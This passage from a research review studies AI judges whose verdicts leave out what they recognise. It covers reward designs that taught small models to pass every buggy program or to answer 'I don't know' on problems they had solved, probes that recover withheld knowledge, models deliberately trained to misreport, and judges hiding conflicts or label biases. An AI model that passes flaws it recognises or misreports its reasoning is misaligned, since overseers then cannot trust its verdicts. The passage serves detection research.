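The paper measures honesty as the share of buggy programs (or underivable puzzles) on which the model gives the honest verdict. A run "collapses" if that share ends at 20% or lower and "survives" if it ends at 60% or higher. The measure counts a bug the model could not find as a failure of honesty, so on its own it does not show the reporting gap.

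No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse in any of the seven conditions, and the researchers fitted no constant to get this result. The table gives the outcomes for code after 100 training steps, or after 200 for Phi at the smaller ratio of 1.25.

| pr/b | 3B coder: buggy programs flagged | 3B coder: sound programs passed | Phi-3.5-mini: buggy programs flagged | Phi-3.5-mini: sound programs passed |
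|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2.00 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3.00 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

At 0.95 both models learned to pass everything. At 1.25 they first fell to 0% and 7%, the early dip that κ predicts, and were still recovering when training stopped. The researchers also trained the coder at 1.25 on buggy programs alone, which sets κ to zero. The dip disappeared, and within 30 steps the model was calling every program buggy, including the sound ones.

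Credit for uncertainty can also go wrong, as it did in the mathematics runs. The model was right on about 70% of the problems it answered, so the break-even penalty for a wrong answer was 2.34 points. With a penalty four times as large, it learned to answer "I don't know" on at least 99% of problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight samples before training. That penalty is close to the 9 points that Kalai and colleagues give for a 90% confidence threshold, so in principle the model should have kept answering the problems it was sure of.

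Some runs slightly below the threshold recovered their honesty. In the logic puzzles with shallower proofs, all four runs at pr/b = 0.95 lost much of it at first but ended between 68% and 85%. The checker rewarded only valid attempts, so the model got better at making them, and p rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, enough to raise pr/b above 1. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between improving attempts and spreading bluffs.

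The researchers tested the explanation with a "lottery" that rewards the honest verdict at random, with probability equal to the starting p. Its expected reward is the same as the checker's at first, but it gives no reward for improving. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed. Of the nine runs with a checker, five survived, two ended in between and two collapsed. For the harder puzzles at a ratio of 0.92, the researchers recorded a forecast in advance that every lottery run would collapse and that each run with a checker had a 4% to 13% chance of recovering within 160 steps. All three lottery runs collapsed, and none of the three runs with a checker recovered in time. Most of the results near the threshold depend on a few runs, and runs that differed only in the order of their training data sometimes ended differently.

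### Paying too much for "buggy"

Making r as large as possible compared with b, as the baseline suggests, does not work. At a ratio of 3 (the last row of the table), both models flagged far more bugs but also called about half of the sound programs buggy.

The coupling that lowers honesty at the start also causes this, in the opposite direction. A strong reward for "buggy" on buggy programs also pushes the judge towards "buggy" on sound programs, and past a certain ratio this outweighs the push towards "correct" from the reward on those programs. From couplings measured before training, the researchers estimated that ratio at about 2.2 for both code models. The damage was absent at a ratio of 2 and severe at 3, but they ran nothing in between, so the experiments don't show where it starts.

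Honesty rises from the first step only at ratios above about 2.1, so almost no ratio lets a code judge avoid both the early dip and the false alarms. The coder's average accuracy over the two kinds of program was 73% before training, and after training it was about 77% at a ratio of 2 and 69% at a ratio of 3. A developer who looked only at bugs caught would choose the ratio of 3 and get a worse judge than the original. In the running example, with p = 0.7 and r = 1, a ratio of 2 means b = 0.35.

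The logic puzzles showed little of this, probably because their sound answers can earn a full reward with a proof, which strengthens the incentive in their favour. The predicted ceiling for these puzzles was about 4, higher than any ratio in the experiments.

### Generous, then cut

If training raises p, a ratio too low for an untrained model may be safe for a trained one. The paper therefore suggests starting with a generous ratio, with the checker in place, and cutting it once the model succeeds often enough to keep p·r/b above 1 at the lower ratio. In the example, p starts at 0.7, so b = 0.8 gives p·r/b = 0.875. If training at the generous ratio raised p to 0.85, the same b would give about 1.06.

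The researchers tried this on the logic puzzles with shallower proofs. They trained a model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut the payoff to a level that would have given the starting model a ratio of 0.95. Because p had risen from 0.77 to 0.87, the ratio was 1.06, and the model stayed between 89% and 99% honest for the next 100 steps. Models trained at the lower payoff from the beginning fell to between 6% and 48% honest before they recovered.

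The benefit was clearer on deeper proofs. Three runs that followed a round of sharpening never fell below 67% honest and ended between 78% and 82%. Three runs at the same payoff without sharpening fell to between 4% and 15% and ended between 20% and 47%. However, at each depth, all the runs with a generous phase started from a single pre-trained model. The researchers did not try the schedule on code, where the generous phase would have to stay under the ceiling.

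### What the collapsed model still represents

A model that calls everything derivable might be unable to tell the puzzles apart any more, or it might still be able to but have stopped reporting the difference. To find out which, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to the model's activations before reinforcement learning, froze it, and applied it to the ten collapsed models with shallower puzzles.

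The probe gives each puzzle a score, and a higher score means "derivable". If the probe had stopped working, a random derivable puzzle would score above a random underivable one about half the time. In the collapsed models this happened 92% to 99% of the time. These models still contained information about whether a puzzle was derivable, although their verdicts no longer reflected it.

After training, the frozen probe gave the underivable puzzles higher scores, mostly above the cutoff that had separated them from the derivable ones before training. With that cutoff, the probe classified 55% to 98% of them as derivable, much as the model itself did. It still ranked the puzzles correctly, but its yes-or-no classifications would have misled anyone who relied on them. A new cutoff would fix this only for someone who had puzzles with known answers to set it.

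On the deeper puzzles, the probe was 90% accurate at the start, and in the six collapsed models it still ranked pairs correctly about 90% to 95% of the time. The researchers did not run this test on the code models, and a probe can detect information that a model does not use. Still, the result is hard to explain if the models simply became less able, and it suggests that a reward can create a reporting gap without much loss of recognition.

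### How far the result carries

The models in these experiments are small, between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, and training lasted 30 to 200 steps. Each code result comes from one run. The researchers also left out a common step in GRPO, which divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. They calculate that including it would have lowered the threshold for one of their models from 1 to about 0.77, but they did not train a model that way.

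The experiments deliberately reward every bluff. Hidden tests existed for every buggy program and would have exposed every bluff if run, so each bug stands in for one that real tests would miss. In actual use, a bluff earns a reward only when the bug gets past the tests.

Deng and colleagues settled on a reward for their 35-billion-parameter judge that gives 1.00 for a verdict of "Accepted" if the official tests agree. A verdict of "Unaccepted" earns up to 1.00 with a working counterexample and at most 0.20 without one. The judge gets another 0.10 if the counterexample breaks a program that the official tests had accepted. A judge that has found a working counterexample therefore always earns more by submitting it than by passing the program, even when the tests missed the bug.

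A judge that is sure there is a bug but can't construct a failing input earns at most 0.20 for saying so, and "accepted" has a higher expected reward whenever the judge expects the tests to miss the bug more than one time in five. Training still raised the judge's rate of finding valid counterexamples for faulty programs from 41% to 63%, and the accuracy of its verdicts on a benchmark of good and bad programs from 71% to 87%.

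Deng and colleagues also tried taking away half a point whenever the judge accepted a faulty program. On the harder problems, the share of its "accepted" verdicts that were right rose from 78% to 81%, but the share of sound programs it accepted fell from 77% to 63%. They left the penalty out of the final judge.

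## How can one tell a judge that misses a flaw from one that does not report it?

Bottman and Oblomkov knew every answer and had fitted a probe before the training began, so they could show that their collapsed models still distinguished the puzzles. A developer who discovers that a judge has passed a broken program usually has neither advantage, but can ask the model about the program again, away from the judging task, or train a probe on its activations. To learn how far to trust these methods, researchers have trained models to misreport on purpose, so that the researchers know in advance what the models leave out.

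### Asking the same model again

The simplest test is for the developer to ask the judge the neutral question about a list of two billion entries in a new conversation, with no rubric and no score to give. If a judge that called Java's binary search correct now explains the overflow, ignorance of Java's integers can't be the reason for its verdict. The MASK benchmark establishes a model's beliefs in much the same way.

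The wording of the question can give away the answer. Mentioning two billion entries points towards the bug, and the judge may never have considered long lists while evaluating the program. If so, it could have recognised the flaw but didn't, which is closer to overlooking it than to withholding it. "Does this function contain a bug?" gives less away, but a model may say yes too readily, so the developer has to ask the same question about sound programs. In an invented example, the model reports a bug in 70 of 100 buggy programs and in 20 of 100 sound ones. If it also says yes to 20% of the buggy programs it doesn't understand, the share of bugs it recognises is (0.70 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or about 63%. Using 70% would overstate the gap between the bugs it recognises and those it reports. The correction isn't needed if the developer asks for an input that makes the program fail and runs the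 program on it.

A wrong answer in the neutral setting is weaker evidence, because a model can fail to produce an answer that it can recognise as correct. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on short factual questions. One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine called the B58. Google's Gemma never answered "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, and gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. But when the researchers asked Gemma whether each candidate answer was correct, "Volvo Buses" scored higher than "BMW" and level with "BMW Group". In all three models and on every topic, asking the model whether an answer was correct separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's probability of generating the answer did. A developer who asked only open questions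 would have wrongly concluded that the models lacked some of this knowledge.

### Probes without labels

A linear probe multiplies each activation in one of the model's layers (its successive stages of computation) by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability, for instance that a program contains a bug. Researchers fit the weights to examples without changing the model. These examples normally need known answers, which people cannot supply for flaws they can't see.

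A year before the weak-to-strong experiments, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs no labels. Contrast-consistent search relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No", and subtracts the average activations of each kind of text so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. It then fits a probe that gives each text a probability of being true. With p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text, the loss for one question is

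[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gives 0.5 would meet this condition, so the second term, the confidence loss, pushes the smaller probability towards zero. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 twice has a loss of 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which of the two resulting groups of answers is true, so the researchers scored each probe both ways and took the higher accuracy.

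Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the probe, which was trained without labels, was right on 71.2% of questions. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, were right on 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels was right on 83.7%. The test most relevant to judges put several wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to see whether the model would imitate the mistakes. This had little effect on most models. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of the probe on its activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

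*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the loss doesn't single out the truth. The proof applies to any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing an even number of letters. A probe has exactly zero loss if it gives the "Yes" text 1 and the "No" text 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. Truth is one of a vast number of such properties, and the theory gives no reason to expect that a fitted probe will find truth rather than whatever stands out most in the activations.

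Experiments by Farquhar and colleagues show that this happens in practice. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews, and many of the probes learned to detect the word and classified the reviews no better than chance. When they added a sentence stating that a character called Alice thought the review positive or negative, the probes' outputs matched Alice's opinion. In a subtler version, the prompt only described Alice as giving wrong answers about companies. Almost half the probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, then matched Alice's answers on companies and the truth on everything else. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes in the film-review test might not represent Alice's opinion, because checking whether two words in the prompt match would give the same result.

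A labeller's conclusions can be just as consistent as the truth. A probe that relies on consistency alone could therefore find the answers of a human simulator, which predicts what the labeller would conclude, and a developer might mistake those answers for what the judge recognises.

Small changes in the prompt also mattered. For one model, adding an instruction to interpret each question literally made the unsupervised probes more accurate on questions that exploit common misconceptions. Farquhar and colleagues saw no principled way to decide which prompt best reveals what a model knows. A developer looking for a neutral question to ask a judge has the same difficulty.

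### Models trained to misreport

To test a method for detecting knowledge that a model does not report, researchers need models known to have such knowledge. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 such models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 datasets. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contains "Bob". With "Bob" in the prompt, a model trained on addition accepts a total whose first digit is one too high, and a model trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another bases its answer on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never".

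The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts, where the truth and the model's output coincide, and tested them on Bob's, where the two differ. During training, a probe could learn to track either one, much as a direct translator and a human simulator give the same answers on easy questions. The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They then calculated how much each probe recovered of the gap between a floor, set by a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers, and a ceiling, set by a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts.

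The best method, a probe trained with labels on pairs of "true" and "false" texts, recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best one reached an AUROC of 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and recovered about 75% of the gap. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% when fitted to the same easy questions, but only 15% when fitted to all the questions, which is the intended use of a method that needs no labels.

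Probes on the middle layers usually followed the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the answer the model was about to give. Someone who probed only the last layers of a judge that reported no flaw might wrongly conclude that it had missed one. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best one on the kind of question the probes were trained on.

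They also tried a detector that learns what probe scores across the layers look like on Alice's easy questions and flags cases that look different, without deciding what is true. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. It did less well on datasets where the models had hardly learned Bob's errors, which suggests that it responded to the errors and not just to the name. A developer could use this kind of detector to choose which verdicts to recheck.

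Quirky models are an easier case than a judge that has learned to pass flaws because it is rewarded for doing so, because they learned the right answers and the errors side by side, with a name in the prompt to switch between them. Details of training also affected how well the probes worked. The 96 models were trained with a method that adjusts the weights only slightly, and adjusting all the weights freely instead reduced the best probe's share of the gap from 76% to 69%. In one model, varying the wording of the prompts reduced the average share over all the probes from 63% to 41%. Success on quirky models therefore shows that a probe can find withheld information, but a probe's failure on a real judge would not establish that the judge had missed the flaw.

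### Three senses in which a judge "knows"

Even a successful probe supports only the weakest of three claims that Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, keep apart.

| Claim | What researchers do | What they would find for the binary search |
|---|---|---|
| The information can be decoded | Train a probe on the activations | The probe separates programs that overflow from sound ones |
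| The information influences the verdict | Edit the activations while the judge runs | Strengthening the overflow signal changes "correct" to "buggy" |
| The judge used the information | Trace what produced the verdict in an unedited run | This verdict depended on the overflow signal |

An edit can add a chosen direction to a judge's activations (steering), remove one (ablation), or copy in activations from a run on a different input (patching). Mukherjee and Sitaram patched 41 judges and found that the verdict typically began to change a little over halfway through the layers, but could be read off directly only about nine-tenths of the way through. How early patching changed a judge's verdict did not predict how much a probe improved on that verdict (the correlation was 0.06), so the amount of information a probe can decode and the point where the verdict forms are separate properties.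 Mukherjee and Sitaram present evidence that information can be decoded from the activations and that the activations influence the verdict, but they do not claim to have shown that the judge uses the decoded information.

An edit can change a verdict without showing that the judge used the information, because the edited activations may never arise in normal operation. For example, the overflow signal may have been too weak to affect the verdict until the researcher made it ten times stronger. The edit may also supply the answer. In *MechELK*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) add a causal check after probing and report that their method elicits correct answers 84.7% of the time. But the procedure they describe chooses what to strengthen by comparing the text containing the correct answer with texts containing wrong ones, so it needs the correct answer from the start. The preprint also misattributes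 contrast-consistent search to Mallen and colleagues, and its figures deserve little weight.

When a judge passes a flawed answer, evidence that it used what it knows about the flaw has to come from something other than the verdict. If the model correctly explains the overflow in a neutral conversation, this shows that it can use what it knows about integers, since it could hardly explain the overflow otherwise, but not that it did so while judging. Written reasoning that mentions the overflow just before a verdict of "correct" is stronger evidence that it did.

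### Ruling out the probe's own learning

A probe is a small trained model, so it may learn to do a task that the larger model never did. One control is to retrain it on shuffled labels, which contain nothing to learn. If it still beats chance on new examples, something in the experiment is leaking the answers. Mallen and colleagues also measured probes with random weights and found that these quite often separated true from false statements once someone had chosen which end of the scale meant "true", so a modest score may mean very little.

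The probe may also pick up something superficial. If buggy programs in the sample tend to be longer, a probe can find them by their length. Mukherjee and Sitaram subtracted the part of the activations they could predict from nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, and fitted the probe to what remained. In their test on 50 judges, this cut the probe's accuracy from 85% to 69%; with shuffled labels, accuracy was 51%. They also checked a subset of examples balanced for length. Neither check accounts for surface features that nobody has thought to measure.

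Probes can also learn facts from their own training data. Gekhman and colleagues prevented this by keeping every person, company and book in the training questions out of the test questions. For a code judge, the equivalent would be to train the probe on some kinds of bug and test it on others, because a probe that has seen many overflows labelled "buggy" may have learned to recognise overflows itself.

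### Does the judge hold anything that another model doesn't?

As another control, researchers train the same probe on a different model's activations. Recent studies seem to disagree about what remains after this comparison.

*Inside-Out* compares how well a model's activations and its outputs separate right answers from wrong ones. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and added the right answer where it was missing. They paired each right answer with each wrong one and counted the pairs in which a score ranked the right answer higher. One question about Volvo had eight such pairs. Ranking by the probability of generating each answer got three pairs right, ranking by asking the model whether each answer was correct got five, and ranking by a probe on the activations got all eight.

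The probe beat the best output-based score for every model and topic. Its average lead was 14% for Llama, 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma. In a test on a 32-billion-parameter model with fewer sampled answers, the lead was 12.5%. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

The best score from the outputs always came from asking the model whether an answer was correct, which is much what an AI judge does. The gap between the probe and the outputs therefore resembles a failure to report, but Gekhman and colleagues did not train these models to conceal anything. They suggest that later stages of training may concentrate probability on a single answer, or favour fluent answers over factual ones. The probe may also have scored higher partly because it was trained on labelled examples, which the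 prompt did not use. Such a gap shows that outputs can leave out information that a probe can decode, but it is weak evidence of dishonesty because a model with no incentive to misreport can have one too.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model has private information about its own chances of answering correctly. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly from its activations on the question alone, then did the same with activations from other models of similar size. If the model has private information, its own activations should predict its success better. Over the full test sets, which covered general knowledge and mathematics, a model's own activations gave no reliable advantage. Only Gemma's activations predicted its own success on factual questions slightly better than other models' activations did,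 and they were also unusually good at predicting the other models' success.

Ashuach and colleagues traced part of this to similarity between the models. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 75% to 80% of questions, so a probe that predicts one model's success also predicts the other's well. They therefore looked separately at the questions that only one of the two models got right. On factual questions, a model's own activations now did better in all nine comparisons, closing about 5% of the gap between the rival probe's score and a perfect one. In mathematics there was still no advantage. The researchers suggest that recalling a fact depends on what each model has stored, while any model can detect the difficulty of a mathematical problem by reading it. They didn't test code, which requires both memory and reasoning.

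The findings are compatible, because a model's activations can contain more than its outputs reveal and still contain little that another model's activations lack. Suppose a probe on a judge's activations finds bugs in code that the judge approved, and a probe on another model's activations finds them equally well. Both models may have understood the bugs, or neither may have, and each may only have represented the code in enough detail for a probe to learn to distinguish buggy code from correct code. The equal results don't show which is true. They also don't rule out a failure to report, because even if many models can recognise an integer overflow, a judge that recognises one and answers "correct" has still failed to report it.

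A more informative comparison would use a weaker model that cannot explain the overflow when asked. If a probe on that model's activations also finds the bugs, its success on the judge is little evidence that the judge recognised them. Success only on the judge would be stronger evidence of recognition, though it would still show only that the information can be decoded from the judge's activations.

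The best evidence that a judge is dishonest is that it passes a program but gives a working counterexample when asked about the program neutrally. It should do this across several wordings of the question, without inventing bugs in sound programs. A probe is most useful when the judge names no flaw in answer to the neutral question, but the result must be checked against the controls before it counts as evidence that the judge recognised the flaw. Even a working counterexample doesn't show why the judge passed the program, so "reporting gap", which covers any cause, is a safer term than "dishonesty".

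## Do current judges hold information that their verdicts leave out?

In three 2026 studies, researchers looked for unreported information in judges that had not been trained to misreport. They found it when judges compared pairs of answers in which the worse one looked better, and when judges weighed conflicting evidence. Irrelevant labels on the answers changed many verdicts, but the judges' explanations seldom mentioned the labels.

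A judge can leave information out of its verdict for different reasons. It may conceal a flaw, concluding that an answer is bad but passing the answer so that someone will accept it. Its output stage may be lossy, meaning that the information is present in its activations but the steps that produce the verdict drop it or give it too little weight. It may also have a bias that it can't report because it can't detect that something irrelevant is affecting its verdict. A better reward might stop concealment without correcting a bias that the judge can't detect.

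One sign of concealment would be a judge changing its verdict when it is told of different consequences, while the answer and the evidence stay the same. None of the three studies varied the consequences, and none shows that a judge intended to conceal anything.

### Fifty judges and answers that look better than they are

Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 open-weight judges (models that anyone can download) on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark about following instructions. In each pair of answers, the worse one looks better, for instance because it is longer or more polished. They showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results to cancel any preference for an answer's position. The judges agreed with the human labels on 45.6% of pairs, and 72% of the judges did worse than guessing. On the benchmark's easy pairs, the median judge was right 89% of the time, so the judges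 could do the task when the worse answer didn't look better.

A probe on the same judges' activations agreed with the labels on 84.6% of the adversarial pairs. That figure is too high, because always choosing the shorter answer is right on 79.9% of them. After the correction for surface features, the probe was right on 68.6%. A subset of pairs balanced for length gives a fair comparison: a probe was right on 68.4% of them and the verdicts on 48.2%, slightly worse than chance.

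If the judges first identified the better answer and then suppressed it, their preference for it might be visible partway through the computation. To look for it, the researchers applied each model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers, which gives the verdict the model would return if it stopped there. On the adversarial pairs, these early verdicts were wrong at every depth, and averaging them over all layers gave 46.1%. This result provides no evidence of suppression, but it doesn't rule it out, because middle layers may hold a preference in a form that the output step can't decode.

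### What the edits changed

The patching experiments copied activations from a run on the same two answers in the opposite order. The verdict typically began to change a little over halfway through the layers, so "output stage" has to mean more than the final choice of a word.

Other edits targeted particular biases. Attention heads are components that carry information from one place in the text to another. Switching off a small group of them reduced the preference for answers in a particular position by 33% to 54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced this preference by 51% on others. Removing a direction in the activations that tracks length changed the measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11. Pushing the activations along the directions for these biases reversed the verdict in about 67% of cases.

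Removing the length bias did not bring the verdicts any closer to the human labels. If the judges had worked out the right answer and the bias had only hidden it, we would expect removing the bias to improve agreement. Telling the judges to ignore length and position did help a little, raising average agreement from 56.8% to 61.7% in a smaller test with six judges and four benchmarks, while a probe reached 68.2%.

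Like Gekhman and colleagues' probe, this one had the advantage of labelled examples. Probes fitted on other benchmarks beat the judges' verdicts on only one of the eight benchmarks Mukherjee and Sitaram used, although a probe trained on pooled data gained about 3 percentage points on benchmarks it hadn't seen. If a judge were hiding a settled opinion about which answer is better, it would probably hold that opinion on every benchmark, and a single probe should be able to find it. The weak transfer suggests that the activations contain many relevant facts about the two answers, and that the probe learns from the labels how to weigh them.

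The evidence therefore fits the explanation that judges lose information when they produce a verdict much better than it fits dishonesty. A similar loss occurs outside judging. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), probes on models playing games with hidden information predicted facts such as an opponent's cards more accurately than the models' stated estimates did.

### Where the probe's advantage disappears

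The gain depends heavily on the benchmark. The first column of figures in the table gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the lengths of the two answers.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict, both orders averaged | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench, easy part | 77% | 81.5% | 87.9% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
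| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

The probe gains a lot on benchmarks where length predicts the label well and little or nothing on the others, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the eight benchmarks. Mukherjee and Sitaram attribute this to surface features distorting verdicts, which leaves more for a probe to recover. But a probe also has more surface information to exploit on benchmarks where length predicts the label well. On RewardBench 2, length alone beats the probe, and once the researchers removed the surface features, the probe was only about 9 points better than one trained on shuffled labels.

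On HH-RLHF, a set of replies that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, the probe did worse than the averaged verdict. Both were close to chance, so this doesn't show that the judges reported everything they recognised. The judges may have recognised little, the labels may be noisy, or the probe may have missed information the judges held.

The researchers also tried rubric scoring, in which the judge marks one answer at a time. They predicted that a probe would have no advantage here, because the judge cannot favour an answer for being longer or coming first when there is no second answer. They found no advantage on two sets of answers in Indian languages, each with 80 human scores. On one set, the correlation with the human scores was −0.006 for the judges' scores and 0.017 for the probe. On the other, it was 0.013 for the judges' scores and −0.053 for the probe. This fits the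 prediction, but it is little evidence about what verdicts leave out, because neither the judges' scores nor the probe had any real relation to the human scores.

### Picking a side when the evidence conflicts

A more direct test is to let judges choose a verdict that reports a problem and see whether they use it. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) did this with judges that check claims against evidence. The claims come mainly from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence that annotators gathered. Each judge received that evidence, so a poor search could not explain its mistakes. The judge could answer that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, is insufficient or is conflicting.

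One claim in the dataset is "face masks cause hypoxia" (a shortage of oxygen). The evidence refutes it for healthy people but includes a qualification about prolonged N-95 use by patients with lung disease, and the claim's label is "conflicting". A panel of three judges answered "refutes", with an average confidence of 0.96.

The panel picked a side on 28 of the 150 claims labelled "conflicting", or 18.7%. Four newer judges, each working alone, did so more often: 21.3% for Mistral Small 4, 29.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra, 30.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 48.0% for gpt-oss-120b. Their prompt discouraged picking a side by listing four situations that call for "conflicting", telling the judge not to reduce such cases to "refutes", and giving three examples that all end in "conflicting". With a neutral prompt that only named and briefly explained the four verdicts, the four judges picked a side on 59% to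 64% of the claims.

In some of the panel's errors, combining the judges' votes discarded information. Xu examined the individual votes in 27 of the panel's 28 cases. In 14, all three judges had picked the same side, but in the other 13, one judge had declined to pick a side and the other two outvoted it. A developer who saw only the panel's verdict would not know that one judge had reported the problem.

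### Asking the judges again

Xu then tested whether the four single judges had recognised the conflicts that they didn't report. In a new conversation, each judge received the claim and the evidence without its earlier verdict, the list of possible verdicts or any mention of fact-checking. It had to say whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and to quote a passage for each side. A side without a quotation counted as absent.

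Before running the test, Xu set three conditions for trusting the answers of any one judge:

- It must say that the evidence is two-sided in at least 70% of the cases where its own verdict had been "conflicting".
- It must say so in fewer than half of the cases where the evidence points one way and its verdict had been right.
- The difference between that last rate and the rate on claims where it had wrongly picked a side must be clearly above zero.

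The first condition excluded two judges. When asked again about cases they had answered "conflicting", gpt-oss-120b recognised both sides in only 56.4% and Mistral Small 4 in 53.8%. Because the second question so often failed to detect conflicts these judges had reported, it can't show whether they failed to recognise the conflicts they left out or recognised them but didn't report them.

GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 met all three conditions. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had picked a side (65.9%), and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45 (62.2%). They were not simply agreeing with the question, because on claims where they had rightly picked a side, GPT-5.6 Terra described the evidence as two-sided only 7.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 only 11.6%.

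By these figures, GPT-5.6 Terra's reporting gap is roughly 28%. It answered "conflicting" on 92 of the 150 claims and, when asked again, recognised the conflict in about 79% of those, or roughly 73. It recognised another 29 conflicts but decided those claims one way, so its verdicts left out 29 of the roughly 102 conflicts it recognised. This estimate ignores 14 claims on which it answered that the evidence was insufficient.

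This follow-up question may have pointed the judge to something it had not considered while choosing a verdict. Xu's other test comes closer to the moment of judging. The judge first listed the evidence for and against the claim, then gave a verdict after receiving the claim, the evidence and its own list. When GPT-5.6 Terra picked a side on a conflicting claim, its list included evidence for the other side in 18 of 27 cases. For Claude Sonnet 5, it was 23 of 33. The typical list had two opposing items.

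The judge had this information when it chose its verdict, but listing an item doesn't mean it concluded that the evidence conflicts. A judge could note the risk to patients with lung disease, decide that it is too minor to support a general claim about masks, and honestly answer "refutes". It would then disagree with the dataset about how much a qualification should count.

Two other findings also seem better explained by a habit of giving definite answers than by concealment. The judges picked a side on 9% to 29% of the 35 claims with insufficient evidence, where they had no opposing evidence to hide. Xu suggests, without testing it, that this may come from training that rewards confident guesses over admitted doubt, the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe. The prompt also had a large effect, which suggests that verdicts depend a lot on where the judge draws the line between "conflicting"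 and the other options.

The probabilities of the possible verdict words show almost no sign of the unreported conflict. The judges write a few sentences of reasoning before the verdict, and Xu measured how likely gpt-oss-120b was to choose each possible word when it reached the verdict. On the 57 conflicting claims where it picked a side in this run, "conflicting" was never among its 20 most likely words. The judge had already settled on a side in its reasoning, so a developer who checks its confidence in the verdict word will not find the doubt there.

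### Labels that nobody has checked

All of Xu's rates depend on the dataset's label "conflicting", which no independent reviewers have confirmed. AVeriTeC's annotators agreed fairly well on verdicts in general, but their agreement on this label is unknown. Xu planned a review by two people working separately but completed only a trial on 20 claims, in which the reviewers gave the same label to 10. One reviewer marked three claims as conflicts that the verdict should preserve, and the other marked two different ones. In another reading of the same 20 claims, nine had no definite truth condition, for example because they gave no date or used a word such as "unfair" without a criterion.

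If people with a written rubric can't agree on which claims are conflicting, some of the judges' apparent errors may be defensible readings. This affects the recognition test less because the judge itself must quote evidence for both sides, but the labels still determine which claims are tested.

Xu used a second set of 100 conflicting claims, made by joining contradictory sentences from before and after an edit to a Wikipedia article. The four judges picked a side on 24% to 38% of them. Some of these conflicts may be updates, in which case choosing the later sentence would be correct.

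Small differences between the judges also mean little. With the same prompt, the same version of gpt-oss-120b gave different verdicts on two hosting services for 22% of the claims that Xu could compare. It picked a side on 48.3% of the conflicting claims on one service and 38.8% on the other.

### Labels that move verdicts and go unmentioned

In the LLMBar and AVeriTeC experiments, judges could recognise something that their verdicts left out. Judges can also leave out the reasons for a verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested this by attaching made-up labels to answers. Six judges chose the better answer in 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of stories, and briefly explained each choice. For example, one answer might be labelled as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950. The researchers then swapped the labels and asked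 again. Other labels described the author as human or AI, old or young, male or female, Black or white, educated or uneducated.

They measured how far each label moved the verdicts and how often the explanations explicitly mentioned it, for instance by praising "the newer response". They call the second measure the cue acknowledgment rate. The paper describes the first as the share of verdicts that flip when the labels are swapped, but its tables give a net difference, in which flips in opposite directions cancel out. In *The Silent Judge*, an earlier study by part of the same group (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), GPT-4o chose the first factual explanation 72% of the time when it carried the new date and 42% when it carried the old one. The net difference was 30 points, so at least 30% of the verdicts changed.

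The results for stories show how far the two measures diverge.

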